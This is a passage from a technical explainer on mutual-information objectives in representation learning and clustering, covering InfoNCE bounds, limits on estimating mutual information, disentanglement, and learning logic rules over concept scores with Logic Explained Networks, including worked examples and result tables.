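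GEMINI doesn't remove the disadvantage of rare concepts either. With two groups, the one-vs-one score equals 2p(1 − p) times the distance between them, where p is the share of the smaller group. This factor is 0.5 for equal halves and about 0.02 for a group with 1% of the examples, so the rare group has to be about 25 times as far from the rest to score as well. A rare group can still score higher than an equal split if it is distant enough, which is impossible under mutual information when every example is assigned with certainty. Networks trained with GEMINI could also leave groups empty. On the crescents, with five groups allowed, a network trained with the Wasserstein distance used four, while one trained with mutual information used all five.

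### Contrastive predictive coding and Deep InfoMax

A grouping network chooses among a few groups. Many self-supervised networks instead output a representation, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that other programs use as input. Summing over all possible values of such a list is infeasible, so researchers maximise a lower bound on the mutual information.

The most widely used bound comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their system encodes a sequence such as a speech recording piece by piece, summarises the pieces so far in a context c, and has to recognise a later piece among N candidates. One candidate is the true continuation and the other N − 1 are random pieces. A function f gives each candidate a positive score, and training minimises the InfoNCE loss:

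L_N = −E[log( f(x⁺, c) / Σ_j f(x_j, c) )]

Here x⁺ is the true continuation, and the sum runs over all N candidates. The fraction is the probability that the system gives to the right answer. The loss is smallest when f is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), the factor by which the context makes x more likely, and this ratio is also what mutual information averages. It follows that

I(x;c) ≥ log N − L_N

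If the system assigns equal probability to all 128 candidates, the loss is 7 bits and the bound is 0. If it always assigns the right answer a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, so the context carries at least 6 bits. The loss cannot fall below 0, so the bound cannot exceed log N, or 7 bits here, even if the true mutual information is hundreds of bits. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes values above this ceiling as likely for natural images.

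The representations were still useful. A linear classifier recognised 64.6% of speech sounds from the learned features, compared with 39.7% from standard audio features and 74.6% for a network trained with labels. Such tasks may not require a large total amount of information. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image can contain thousands of bits, while a label for one of 1,024 categories contains 10.

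Which bits a representation keeps therefore matters more than how many. *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep InfoMax, which trains a network to tell whether a summary and a set of image features come from the same image. The global version rewards a summary for being informative about the whole image, so the encoder may use its limited capacity on noise in a few pixels. The local version maximises the average mutual information between the summary and each patch. A detail found in only one patch adds no information about the others, so the encoder gains more by keeping what many patches share. Hjelm and colleagues found the local version better for classification and the global one better for reconstructing the image. They could also push the representation towards a chosen distribution, for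 example one with independent components.

### How much mutual information anyone can certify

The ceiling of InfoNCE is one case of a general limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information, provided the bound is correct with 99% probability whatever the distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, such a procedure returns a value of at most

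2 ln N + 5

with at least 96% probability. The formula is in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. A million samples can certify no more than about 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. A sample of N items drawn evenly from a list much longer than N² is unlikely to contain repeats, so a sample without repeats could have come from such a list or from an unlimited supply. The list's entropy is only a little over 2 ln N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A lower bound that must be correct for the list therefore can't exceed that value, even when the sample came from the unlimited supply. The argument covers all estimators. McAllester and Stratos also identified an error in an earlier proof that a neural estimator needed far fewer samples.

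The theorem has little effect on clustering into a few groups, since ten groups carry at most 3.32 bits. For large values of mutual information, McAllester and Stratos proposed giving up the guarantee. They estimate two entropies separately, each by how well a trained model predicts the data, and subtract one from the other. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it outperformed the existing lower bounds in their synthetic tests. Making assumptions about the distribution would also avoid the theorem, which applies only to procedures that must work for every distribution.

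In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argued that InfoNCE should not be considered a valid estimator of mutual information, and corrected it with a small modification. The corrected version gave the most accurate estimates in their comparison, but the representations it learned did no better on downstream tasks. They take this as evidence that accurate estimates are not why contrastive training works.

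### Tighter bounds and worse representations

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, had reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They cut MNIST digits into top and bottom halves and trained an encoder for each half by maximising a bound on the mutual information between their outputs. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the digit from the encoded top half. A linear classifier using the raw pixels of the top half was right about 85% of the time.

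Their first test used encoders that are invertible by construction, so the input can always be recovered from the output. Mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations, just as it doesn't change when someone reorders the bars of a histogram:

I(f(X); g(Y)) = I(X;Y)

Every setting of these encoders therefore has the same, maximal mutual information, so training could not increase the exact objective. Yet both the estimate and the classifier's accuracy rose during training because of a bias in the estimator. Tschannen and colleagues then trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier fail, and accuracy dropped well below that of raw pixels, although mutual information was still maximal. A compressed image file likewise keeps all the information in the picture, but a linear classifier could make little use of its bits.

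They also varied the critic, the function that scores whether two halves belong together. A more flexible critic can only tighten the bound. With one of the two bounds they tested, a small neural network critic gave the tightest values, but its representations barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic, which combines the two representations through a single matrix multiplication, gave the loosest values and better representations. In another test, they trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected encoder to exactly the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoder gave clearly higher accuracy, although the two did equally well when trained with labels.

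Tschannen and colleagues suggest that these methods work as metric learning, which places related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. With a simple critic, the InfoNCE loss has the same form as an established metric-learning loss. This would explain why the choice of pairs matters so much. The bound holds only if the wrong candidates are independent random draws; otherwise, the estimate can exceed the true value. Van den Oord and colleagues nevertheless got slightly better speech features, 65.5% instead of 64.6%, when the wrong candidates came from the same speaker. This breaks the independence condition but stops the system from telling candidates apart by voice.

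Paired views only partly answer the objection about invertible transformations. They train the network to ignore certain differences, such as the crop or the colour balance, but the network can still encode the shared information in any invertible way. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) replaces the KL divergence in mutual information with a distance that depends on the geometry of the data. It does this for continuous representations, as GEMINI does for groups.

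### Why unlabelled images cannot fix the factors

To read concepts off a representation, we need more than information that a classifier can use. Ideally, each number in the representation would stand for one factor, such as size or brightness. This property is called disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee it.

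Imagine that two independent factors, size s and brightness b, generate a set of images, and that both follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Define two new factors:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

Like s and b, u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that draws u and v, computes s and b from them and then produces the image generates the same images with the same frequencies. But changing u alone changes both size and brightness. No number of images is enough to determine which pair is the real one, and a method that finds s and b is wrong if u and v were the true factors. The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors above one and to other distributions. In every case it covers, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making each new factor depend on all the old ones.

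Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image data sets with known factors. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method together with its strength of regularisation explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. No score computed without labels reliably identified the good models. When settings chosen on one data set with one measure were tested on another data set with another measure, they were at least as good as random settings in only 54.9% of trials.

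*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) restates the theorem and adds that real data may still have structure a suitable method can exploit, if the assumptions fit both the model and the data. Identifiability results specify assumptions under which the data do determine the factors. For example, if the observations are linear mixtures of independent sources, the sources can be recovered provided they aren't normally distributed. Sources in nonlinear mixtures can't be recovered in general, but Locatello and colleagues cite results showing that they can be when the data have a structure in time. They also find it promising to use information about which examples belong together, though they describe this as a weak form of supervision.

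### Usable information

Ordinary mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but to a reader without the key they are useless. The authors therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

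I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average uncertainty about Y that any predictor in V achieves from X, where uncertainty is −log of the probability given to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor does not see X. If V contains every possible predictor, their difference is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing X can increase the usable information, as decryption does, although it can never increase mutual information. This fits the experiments with invertible encoders, which all kept the same information but differed in how much of it a linear classifier could use. Xu and colleagues also proved that a sample gives a reliable estimate if V is simple enough, with an error that typically falls as one over the square root of the sample size.

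The choice of V is itself an assumption, and in the digit example much depends on it. If V contains only predictors that read a single concept score, parity has 1 bit of usable information. Of the other 125 even splits, the 25 that differ from parity by swapping one even digit for one odd digit have 0.28 bits, and the remaining 100 have 0.11. But this ranking exists only because someone included Even and Odd among the inputs. With the ten digit scores alone, all 126 splits have 0.11 bits, and parity is again no better than the rest.

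## Learning rules over named concepts without rule labels

In the 2020 system, the concept classifier learns Even and Odd from labelled images, and its scores for them are among the rule network's inputs. Ciravegna and colleagues call their procedure for finding rules over such scores Information-Based Learning of Constraints. The rules it finds are then used to train the concept classifier further.

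### Given constraints and learned constraints

In this work, a constraint is an equation that the concept scores should satisfy. The simplest kind is a label. If someone has marked an image as a seven, the score for Seven minus 1 should be 0. Another kind is a rule that people already know. Ciravegna's doctoral thesis, *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (2025), describes how to turn such a rule into a penalty. The penalty for "If Nine then Odd" is the score for Nine multiplied by (1 − the score for Odd). An image that scores 0.9 for Nine and 0.3 for Odd has a penalty of 0.63, and the penalty would be 0 if the score for Nine fell to 0 or the score for Odd rose to 1.

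The loss of the concept classifier adds up the penalties φ̂_j for all given constraints, each over the images it applies to, plus a small penalty on the size of the weights:

U(f) = Σ_j Σ_x φ̂_j(f(x)) + γ_f ‖f‖

The framework allows known rules here, but in the 2020 experiments the labels were the only given constraints.

The rule network ψ has to find constraints that nobody supplied. Training it merely to satisfy its own equations would be pointless, because a constant output satisfies them all, and so do m copies of one rule. The images on which each rule should hold are also unknown. Maximising mutual information deals with both problems. The entropy of the average output favours m rules that hold about equally often, and the conditional entropy favours a single rule for each image. The support of each rule then follows from the outputs. The loss is

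D(ψ, f) = −I(Y;Ψ) + γ_ψ ‖ψ‖₁

where Y is the list of concept scores for an image and Ψ is the rule that holds for it. (The published formula for the conditional entropy lacks its logarithm, evidently a misprint.) The last term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the rule network's weights. It pushes unimportant weights to zero, so each rule depends on only a few concepts, which keeps the formulas short.

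### From rule outputs to probabilities

Entropy requires probabilities that add up to 1, but each rule unit has its own output between 0 and 1, and several units can be near 1 together. A softmax converts the outputs. With m rules, the probability that rule z is the one that holds for x is

P_z(x) = exp(β ψ_z(f(x))) / Σ_h exp(β ψ_h(f(x)))

In the first 2020 paper, a rule is an equation ψ_z(f(x)) = 0, so it is satisfied when ψ is 0, not 1 as in the later papers. The formula there therefore has −β in place of β. Both versions give the same probabilities, because replacing ψ with 1 − ψ multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by the same factor.

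A softmax responds only to differences between its inputs. If the outputs could take any value, a rule could get a probability near 1 just by exceeding the others, without being anywhere near the value that means "satisfied". Ciravegna and colleagues prevent this by keeping every output between 0 and 1, but then no two outputs can differ by more than 1. With ten rules and β = 1, a rule that holds perfectly while the other nine fail would have a probability of only 0.23. They therefore choose β so that this ideal case has a probability θ close to 1:

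θ = e^β / (e^β + m − 1)

Solving for β gives

β = log(θ(m − 1)) − log(1 − θ)

with natural logarithms. They set θ to 0.99. For ten rules β is log 8.91 − log 0.01 = 2.19 + 4.61, or about 6.8. For two rules it is 4.6, and for fifty it is 8.5.

With this scaling, a probability of 0.99 requires one output at 1 and all the others at 0. If two of the ten rules hold fully for an image, each has a probability of just under one half, and the conditional entropy for that image is about 1 bit. Overlap therefore lowers the mutual information, but Ciravegna and colleagues accept that several rules may hold for one image. Because probabilities are capped at 0.99, the mutual information for ten rules is at most 3.21 bits, slightly less than log₂ 10 = 3.32.

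### Alternating and joint training

The full problem is to find the f and ψ that minimise U(f) + D(ψ, f). Ciravegna and colleagues train the two networks in turns:

1. Train f on U alone, without any rules.
2. Freeze f and train ψ on D.
3. Freeze ψ and train f on U + D.
4. Freeze f and train ψ on D again, then return to step 3.

Training alternated between f and ψ for four rounds. Each round had 200 passes through the data for f and 50 for ψ, making 1,000 passes in total. After each turn of ψ, its weakest connections were removed and it was retrained.

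Unlabelled images first affect the concept classifier in step 3. Suppose one rule unit responds to Odd and another to Even, and an unlabelled image scores 0.6 for Odd and 0.5 for Even. Both units' outputs are uncertain, so the conditional entropy is high. Because ψ is frozen, training can lower the entropy only by changing f, for instance by raising the score for Odd and lowering the score for Even. All twelve scores depend on the same 30 hidden units, so changing the Odd and Even scores can also change the digit scores.

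The paper argues that this procedure must converge because every step minimises the same function. At best, this means the loss settles at some value, which doesn't guarantee good rules or a better classifier.

Joint training changes both networks together. Because D also depends on f, training maximises the mutual information between the images and the rules, instead of between the concept scores and the rules. The concept scores become an intermediate layer that training can alter to suit the rules. Raising the Odd score for any half of the images and lowering it for the rest would increase the mutual information, even if the first half didn't show odd digits. Only the labelled images count against such a change, and with one label per class there are about ten of them in a training set of 20,000.

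The group's next paper adds that the rule losses can dominate the optimisation, which again leads to poor solutions. The group first trained f on the labels alone, and found that training the two networks alternately from there worked better than training them together. Alternating does not remove this risk completely, because step 3 also changes the concept scores to raise the mutual information. But by then ψ is frozen, and it has learned from scores that already fit the labels.

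### Rules about a chosen class

Learning rules by mutual information doesn't let users choose what the rules are about. Someone who doesn't know what "even" means would want a rule that connects Even with the digits, and would learn little from the equally valid rule that a zero is not a two. *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* (FOL stands for first-order logic), also from 2020 and by Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, lets the user pick a "driving class" i. One rule unit, ψ_i, then has to reproduce the classifier's score for that class, f_i, from the scores for the other classes. The unit could do this trivially by copying f_i, so the method sets that input to 0.

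There are two losses, both summed over all images, with or without labels. For an "if and only if" rule the loss is

L↔ = Σ_x |f_i(x) − ψ_i(f(x))|

and for an "if" rule it is

L→ = Σ_x max{0, f_i(x) − ψ_i(f(x))}

Suppose the driving class is Bird. An image with a Bird score of 0.9 and a rule output of 0.4 adds 0.5 to either loss. An image with a Bird score of 0.2 and a rule output of 0.9 adds 0.7 to the first loss and nothing to the second, because "if bird then beak" allows other things to have beaks. A unit that always outputs 1 would have an "if" loss of zero, so its training also uses the available labels for the driving class.

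In 2021, Ciravegna and colleagues added a loss for the opposite direction, which gives sufficient conditions for a class, and replaced the absolute difference with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They kept mutual information for clustering but did not cover training on partly labelled data in that paper.

The class-driven versions don't use rule labels either, but they use the classifier's score as a target, and each rule has a named subject from the start. The losses also affect the classifier. If a rule unit has learned that birds have beaks, an unlabelled image with a high score for Beak and a low score for Bird has a high loss, which training can reduce by raising the Bird score or lowering the Beak score.

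A user may also want several rules for one class, each covering some of its members. The second 2020 paper nests mutual information inside the class for this purpose. It assigns several rule units to class i and gives each image a weight proportional to its score for the class:

w_i(x) = f_i(x) / Σ_x′ f_i(x′)

The averages in the mutual information then use these weights. For example, suppose two images of birds and two other images have Bird scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. One rule unit is active for the first bird and both other images, and a second unit is active for the second bird. The weights raise the mutual information from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, because the images without birds no longer count and the two birds activate different units. The paper describes this combination but reports results only for the three basic losses, one at a time.

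### Effects on the concept classifier

For the digits, the first 2020 paper used 20,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for testing, with either two or ten rules. An image counts as correct only if all twelve predictions are right, so a network that recognises a seven but fails to mark it as odd scores nothing for that image.

The other data set was PASCAL-Part, which has photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles, with labels for the objects and their parts. After merging very specific parts, the authors had 62 concepts, 6,103 images and fifty rules. They trained on features from ResNet50, a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled images, rather than on pixels. They measured performance by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all concepts. F1 combines the share of a concept's predicted cases that are right with the share of its true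 cases that the classifier finds.

| Data and labels per class | No rules | Alternating training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 (accuracy, %) | 31.7 ± 2.1 | 46.5 ± 1.4 | 38.7 ± 3.7 |
| Digits, 10 (accuracy, %) | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 0.9 | 71.6 ± 1.7 |
| Digits, 100 (accuracy, %) | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 86.0 ± 0.1 |
| PASCAL-Part, 10 (F1, %) | 54.0 ± 0.3 | 56.8 ± 0.2 | 55.8 ± 0.7 |
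| PASCAL-Part, 50 (F1, %) | 60.5 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.4 | 61.3 ± 0.5 |
| PASCAL-Part, all labels (F1, %) | 62.6 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 63.7 ± 0.4 |

The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations. With one label per class, alternating training raised accuracy on the digits by 14.8 points. The gain shrank to 2.9 points with ten labels and 2.2 with a hundred. Joint training was clearly worse than alternating training only in the first row. The two were equal with ten labels per class on the digits, and 0.1 points apart with full labels on PASCAL-Part. The paper reports that joint training also maximised the mutual information less well, and all its published rules come from alternating training.

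The second paper used a larger part of PASCAL-Part, with 10,103 images and 64 concepts, 16 of which served as driving classes. It also used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 labelled attributes such as "grey hair". The authors added five opposites to these attributes, such as Old for the existing Young, and used the five resulting pairs as the driving classes. All figures are macro F1 scores in per cent.

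| Training | PASCAL-Part, 10 labels per class | PASCAL-Part, 100 labels per class | CelebA, 25 labels per class | CelebA, 100 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 57.0 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 0.2 | 54.7 ± 0.4 | 60.0 ± 0.1 |
| Mutual information | 58.1 ± 0.2 | 63.7 ± 0.2 | 55.0 ± 0.3 | 60.4 ± 0.2 |
| "If" rules | 58.5 ± 0.2 | 63.6 ± 0.2 | 56.1 ± 0.1 | 60.9 ± 0.2 |
| "If and only if" rules | 57.1 ± 0.1 | 63.9 ± 0.1 | 55.1 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.2 |

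The gains here range from 0.1 to 1.5 points, and several are no larger than the variation between runs. "If" rules did best in three of the four columns. Ciravegna and colleagues attribute the small gains on CelebA to attributes such as Attractive, which may be hard to learn from a few examples. They also looked at the driving classes separately from the others and found no clear pattern, as sometimes only one group improved. With ten labels per class on PASCAL-Part, mutual information added 2.8 points in the first paper and 1.1 in the second, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up even with similar data.

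### What caused the gains

The baseline, which had no rules, learned only from labelled images. The other versions also used the unlabelled images, of which there were nearly 20,000 for the digits in the first row of the table. Learning from both kinds of data is called semi-supervised learning, and it often improves a classifier even when no rules are used.

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the simplest such methods, entropy minimisation, which adds a loss term that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled examples, whichever class they favour. If members of a class form a cluster, this moves the boundaries between classes into the gaps between clusters. Mutual information contains a very similar term, the conditional entropy, though here it applies to the rule outputs and affects the concept scores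 only through the rule network. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from more confident predictions, whatever the rules were.

An earlier experiment suggests how large this effect can be. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, trained a network on MNIST with 100 labelled digits and treated the rest as unlabelled. They wrote down one rule in advance, that exactly one of the ten digit concepts is true of each image, and used the loss

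−log Σ_i p_i Π_{j≠i} (1 − p_j)

The sum is the probability that exactly one concept is true if each is true independently with probability p_i. The network scored 78.5% without unlabelled images, 96.3% with plain entropy minimisation and 98.4% with the rule. Entropy minimisation alone accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement. The rule also rewards confident predictions, so even the last two points aren't purely due to logic. These scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) reports only 85.3% for the same rule loss with 100 labels.

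*A Probabilistic Model for Discriminative and Neuro-Symbolic Semi-Supervised Learning* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2020) treats entropy minimisation and logical rules as ways to express prior expectations about which labels are possible. For the digits, entropy minimisation favours a confident choice of any combination of concepts, including impossible ones such as "seven and even", while a complete set of true rules allows only the ten combinations that occur.

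Rules should therefore help most when a network's confident predictions often break them. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, tested this on tasks with many interdependent outputs. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path, weighted by terrain, across a map from the game Warcraft II. It found the best path in 44.8% of cases without the rule that the output must be a connected path, and in 50.9% with it. Adding plain entropy minimisation raised this to 51.5%. Minimising entropy only among valid paths instead raised it to 55.0%. Every training map was labelled, so the gain from the rule cannot come from extra data. The researchers included fully labelled tasks partly because, as they acknowledge, a loss on unlabelled data may give a method an unfair advantage over the baseline.

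People supplied the rule in that study, and it was correct. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) also used correct rules supplied by people, which defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others and kept accuracy high with few concept labels. The rule network in the 2020 method instead learns from the classifier's predictions, so its rules can repeat the classifier's mistakes. With one label per class, more than two thirds of the baseline's answers contained at least one error.

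The two 2020 papers contain some evidence of their own. One comparison on digits, with one label per class, used the same labelled images, starting weights and shared settings with and without rules. Accuracy stayed flat while only the rule network was training, then rose within a few passes once the mutual information was added to the classifier's loss. This links the gain to the new term, but that term contains both the rules and the reward for confidence. The results on fully labelled PASCAL-Part images are more informative. F1 rose from 62.6% to 63.8% without any unlabelled data, so extra images can't explain the gain.

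Tuning could explain part of the difference between the baseline and the versions with rules. The baseline had three possible learning rates. The versions with rules also had three possible values each for the L1 penalty, the weight of the mutual information and the balance between its two entropies, which makes 81 combinations if all were tried. By contrast, Oliver and colleagues gave every method, including the baseline, 1,000 trials to find good settings. In an earlier study of small colour photographs, one semi-supervised method had reduced the error from 34.9% to 12.4%. When Oliver and colleagues tested the same method, the error fell only from 20.3% to 16.4%, because their baseline was much better. They also object to choosing settings on a validation set much larger than the labelled training set. In the digit experiment with one label per class, the validation set had about 500 times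 as many images as the labelled set.

How much of the 14.8-point gain came from the rules is unknown. A direct test would be to train the same concept classifier without a rule network, and with equal tuning, to minimise the entropy of its own twelve scores on the same unlabelled digits, but neither 2020 paper reports such a run.

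## How a trained unit becomes a logical formula

A trained rule unit has one weight for each input and a bias, a constant that it adds to the weighted sum. If every input is either true or false, the number of input combinations is limited, so we can try them all and note which ones switch the unit on.

A unit with the inputs Even and Odd, weights of 8 and −8, and a bias of −4 computes the total a = 8·Even − 8·Odd − 4. It then passes a through the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

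| Even | Odd | Total | Output | Output after thresholding at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −12 | about 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.018 | 0 |

The two input columns and the last column form the unit's truth table. Only the second row ends in 1, so the formula in disjunctive normal form has a single clause:

Even ∧ ¬Odd

This formula matches the unit when every input is 0 or 1, but it can misdescribe the unit when a concept classifier produces scores in between. Suppose an image scores 0.6 for Even and 0.4 for Odd. After thresholding, Even is true and Odd is false, so the formula is true. But the unit's total is 4.8 − 3.2 − 4 = −2.4, which gives an output of 0.083. The unit's output exceeds 0.5 only when the score for Even is more than 0.5 higher than the score for Odd.

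### Substituting hidden units

Most rule networks have a hidden layer between the concepts and the rule units. In the second 2020 paper, Ciravegna and colleagues round every unit's output to 0 or 1, layer by layer, and write a truth table for each unit. The formula of a rule unit then refers to hidden units, which have no names, so they finally replace each hidden unit with its own formula.

Call the unit above h₁, and add a second hidden unit h₂ with the weights reversed, so that its formula is "Odd and not Even". A rule unit takes h₁ and h₂ as inputs, with weights of 8 and 8 and a bias of −4. It outputs 0.018 when both are off and at least 0.982 when one or both are on, so its formula is h₁ ∨ h₂. Substitution gives

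(Even ∧ ¬Odd) ∨ (Odd ∧ ¬Even)

which is true when exactly one of the two concepts is.

Rounding can introduce errors that the next layer magnifies. In the paper's illustration, one hidden unit outputs 0.6 for a certain combination of concepts, and the method rounds this to 1 when it evaluates the next layer. A unit with a weight of 8 on that input and a bias of −6 would output 0.88 for an input of 1, but only 0.23 for the actual value of 0.6. The formula would then be true where the network's output is close to 0. With more layers, this can happen more often, and the substituted formulas become longer. The 2021 paper recommends few hidden layers for networks of this kind.

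### Keeping the truth table short

Each additional input doubles the number of rows. The bird photographs in one of the 2021 experiments have 108 attributes, such as the colour of the wings or the shape of the beak, which would require about 3 × 10³² rows. There are only 11,788 photographs, so nearly all the rows match no photograph in the dataset.

One remedy is to list only the combinations that occur. In 2021, Ciravegna and colleagues passed the data through the network, thresholded the concept scores and the outputs, and recorded the results in an "empirical truth table". In their version of the bird data, all photographs of a species share the same attribute labels, so the labels contain at most 200 different combinations. Each example that switches a unit on contributes one "and" clause, and duplicates are merged. The number of examples behind each clause shows how much it matters,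 and they suggest leaving out clauses with very few examples, which may come from outliers. Standard algorithms can then shorten the result, for instance by reducing "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

This remedy does not settle how the formula should treat unseen combinations. With perfect concept scores, only two of the four rows for Even and Odd occur, and "Even", "not Odd" and "Even and not Odd" all fit them. The recipe produces the last one because it includes every input. If a new image scores below 0.5 for both concepts, "not Odd" is true and the other two formulas are false, and the two observed rows do not determine which answer is correct.

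The other remedy is pruning, which removes connections from the network itself. After training with the L1 penalty, the 2020 method removes the connection with the smallest absolute weight from each unit, trains for a few more passes to let the remaining weights adjust, and repeats this until every unit has q inputs. The user sets q, called the fan-in, in advance to at least 2. Each unit's truth table then has 2^q rows, regardless of the number of concepts. The 2021 paper suggests values of q from 2 to 9, which give 4 to 512 rows, citing psychological research on how many items people can hold in mind.

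A low fan-in also limits what the network can express. With one hidden layer and a fan-in of 3, a rule can depend on at most nine concepts. A fixed fan-in can keep inputs the network doesn't need, so unnecessary concepts can appear in a formula. For example, the unit for "Even and not Odd" would classify real digits just as well without its second input, because 8·Even − 4 is already 4 for even digits and −4 for odd ones, but with a fan-in of 2 the method would still keep a second input.

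### From local to global rules

A formula is a local rule if it holds only on the support of its unit, as "Even and not Odd" does. Such a rule is informative if a few terms are enough to pick out a recognisable set of examples. The second 2020 paper gives "eyes or sunglasses" as a rule that might hold for pictures with faces but not for other pictures.

A global rule holds for every example. If the supports of all m rules together cover the data, at least one rule is true of each example, and joining them with "or" gives a global formula. Such a formula is usually long and hard to interpret, so Ciravegna and colleagues convert it into conjunctive normal form, an "and" of "or" clauses. For the two local rules "Even and not Odd" and "Odd and not Even", the conversion takes one term from each rule in every possible way:

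- Even ∨ Odd
- Even ∨ ¬Even
- ¬Odd ∨ Odd
- ¬Odd ∨ ¬Even

The second and third are always true and can be dropped. What remains is

(Even ∨ Odd) ∧ (¬Odd ∨ ¬Even)

An "and" is true only if all its parts are true, so each clause is a global rule on its own. Every image is even or odd, and no image is both.

The number of clauses can grow exponentially with the number of rules. If each of m rules is a single "and" clause with k terms, taking one term from each rule in every possible way gives k^m clauses. Ten rules of three terms give 59,049 clauses before simplification, and ten rules that mention all twelve digit concepts give about 62 billion. Both papers point out that the conversion takes only polynomial time once each rule is in conjunctive normal form. That bound is polynomial in the size of the rules but still exponential in their number, because ten rules with c clauses each have c^10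 combinations.

Global rules also fail if some examples activate no unit, since the "or" is false for those examples. Training doesn't prevent this. The rules about a chosen class don't need to be converted, because their "if" or "if and only if" already applies to all examples.

### Three designs of Logic Explained Networks

A rule network that is easy to convert into formulas may be too simple to learn a difficult task. The 2021 paper offers three designs, which differ mainly in where they prune.

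In the ψ network, a design from 2020, every unit is a sigmoid with the same small number of inputs, so each hidden unit has its own formula and a person can follow the logic through the whole network. These constraints reduce accuracy. Ciravegna and colleagues rate the network's capacity to learn as low and consider it unsuitable for complex classification. They also rate its explanations as low in quality, because a network that has learned a task badly yields inaccurate formulas for it.

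The μ network prunes only the input concepts. For each concept, the method takes the square root of the sum of its squared outgoing weights and divides it by the largest such value. It removes every concept that scores below a threshold, set at 0.5 in the experiments. If the square roots for three concepts are 4, 3 and 1, their scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the third concept is removed. The layers after the inputs can have any number of connections and any type of unit, so the network learns nearly as well as an unrestricted one. A truth table over the remaining concepts then gives the formula for each output. However, the hidden units lose their meaning. All outputs must also share the same concepts, which rarely suits problems with many classes, so each class gets its own small network.

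The ReLU network keeps all its connections. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a single example, some hidden units are therefore at 0 and the others simply pass on their totals, so the network up to its output function reduces to one weighted sum. Pruning applies only to the weights of that sum, which the method calculates for the purpose of explanation. Consider a small network with two hidden units:

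r₁ = ReLU(Even − Odd)
r₂ = ReLU(Odd − Even)
output = σ(8r₁ + 8r₂ − 4)

For an image of a four, only r₁ is active, and the network reduces to σ(8·Even − 8·Odd − 4), the unit from the start of this section. For a nine, only r₂ is active, and the network reduces to σ(8·Odd − 8·Even − 4). Both images have an output of 0.982 and belong to the same group, but their weights have opposite signs, so the explanation is "Even and not Odd" for the four and "Odd and not Even" for the nine.

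This design learns as well as any ReLU network of its size because the explanations do not change the model. However, each explanation applies to only one example. Joining explanations with "or" can produce a formula for a whole class, but according to the paper, examples of one class may have very different explanations, and a single explanation may reveal little about the network as a whole. The paper rates the ReLU network highest for learning and lowest for interpretability.

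### Selecting concepts by entropy

Pruning happens after training or partway through it, and removing connections can damage what the network has learned. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, built the selection of concepts into the training objective instead. Each class has its own first layer, which computes the importance of concept j as γ_j, the sum of the absolute weights leaving it. A softmax makes the concepts compete:

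α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l/τ)

The temperature τ is a setting that makes the competition sharper when it is low. The layer then divides every α by the largest one and multiplies each concept score by the result, so the most important concept passes through unchanged and the others become weaker. Training minimises

L + λ Σ_i H(αⁱ)

where L is the usual classification loss, H(αⁱ) is the entropy of the concept weights for class i, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and brevity.

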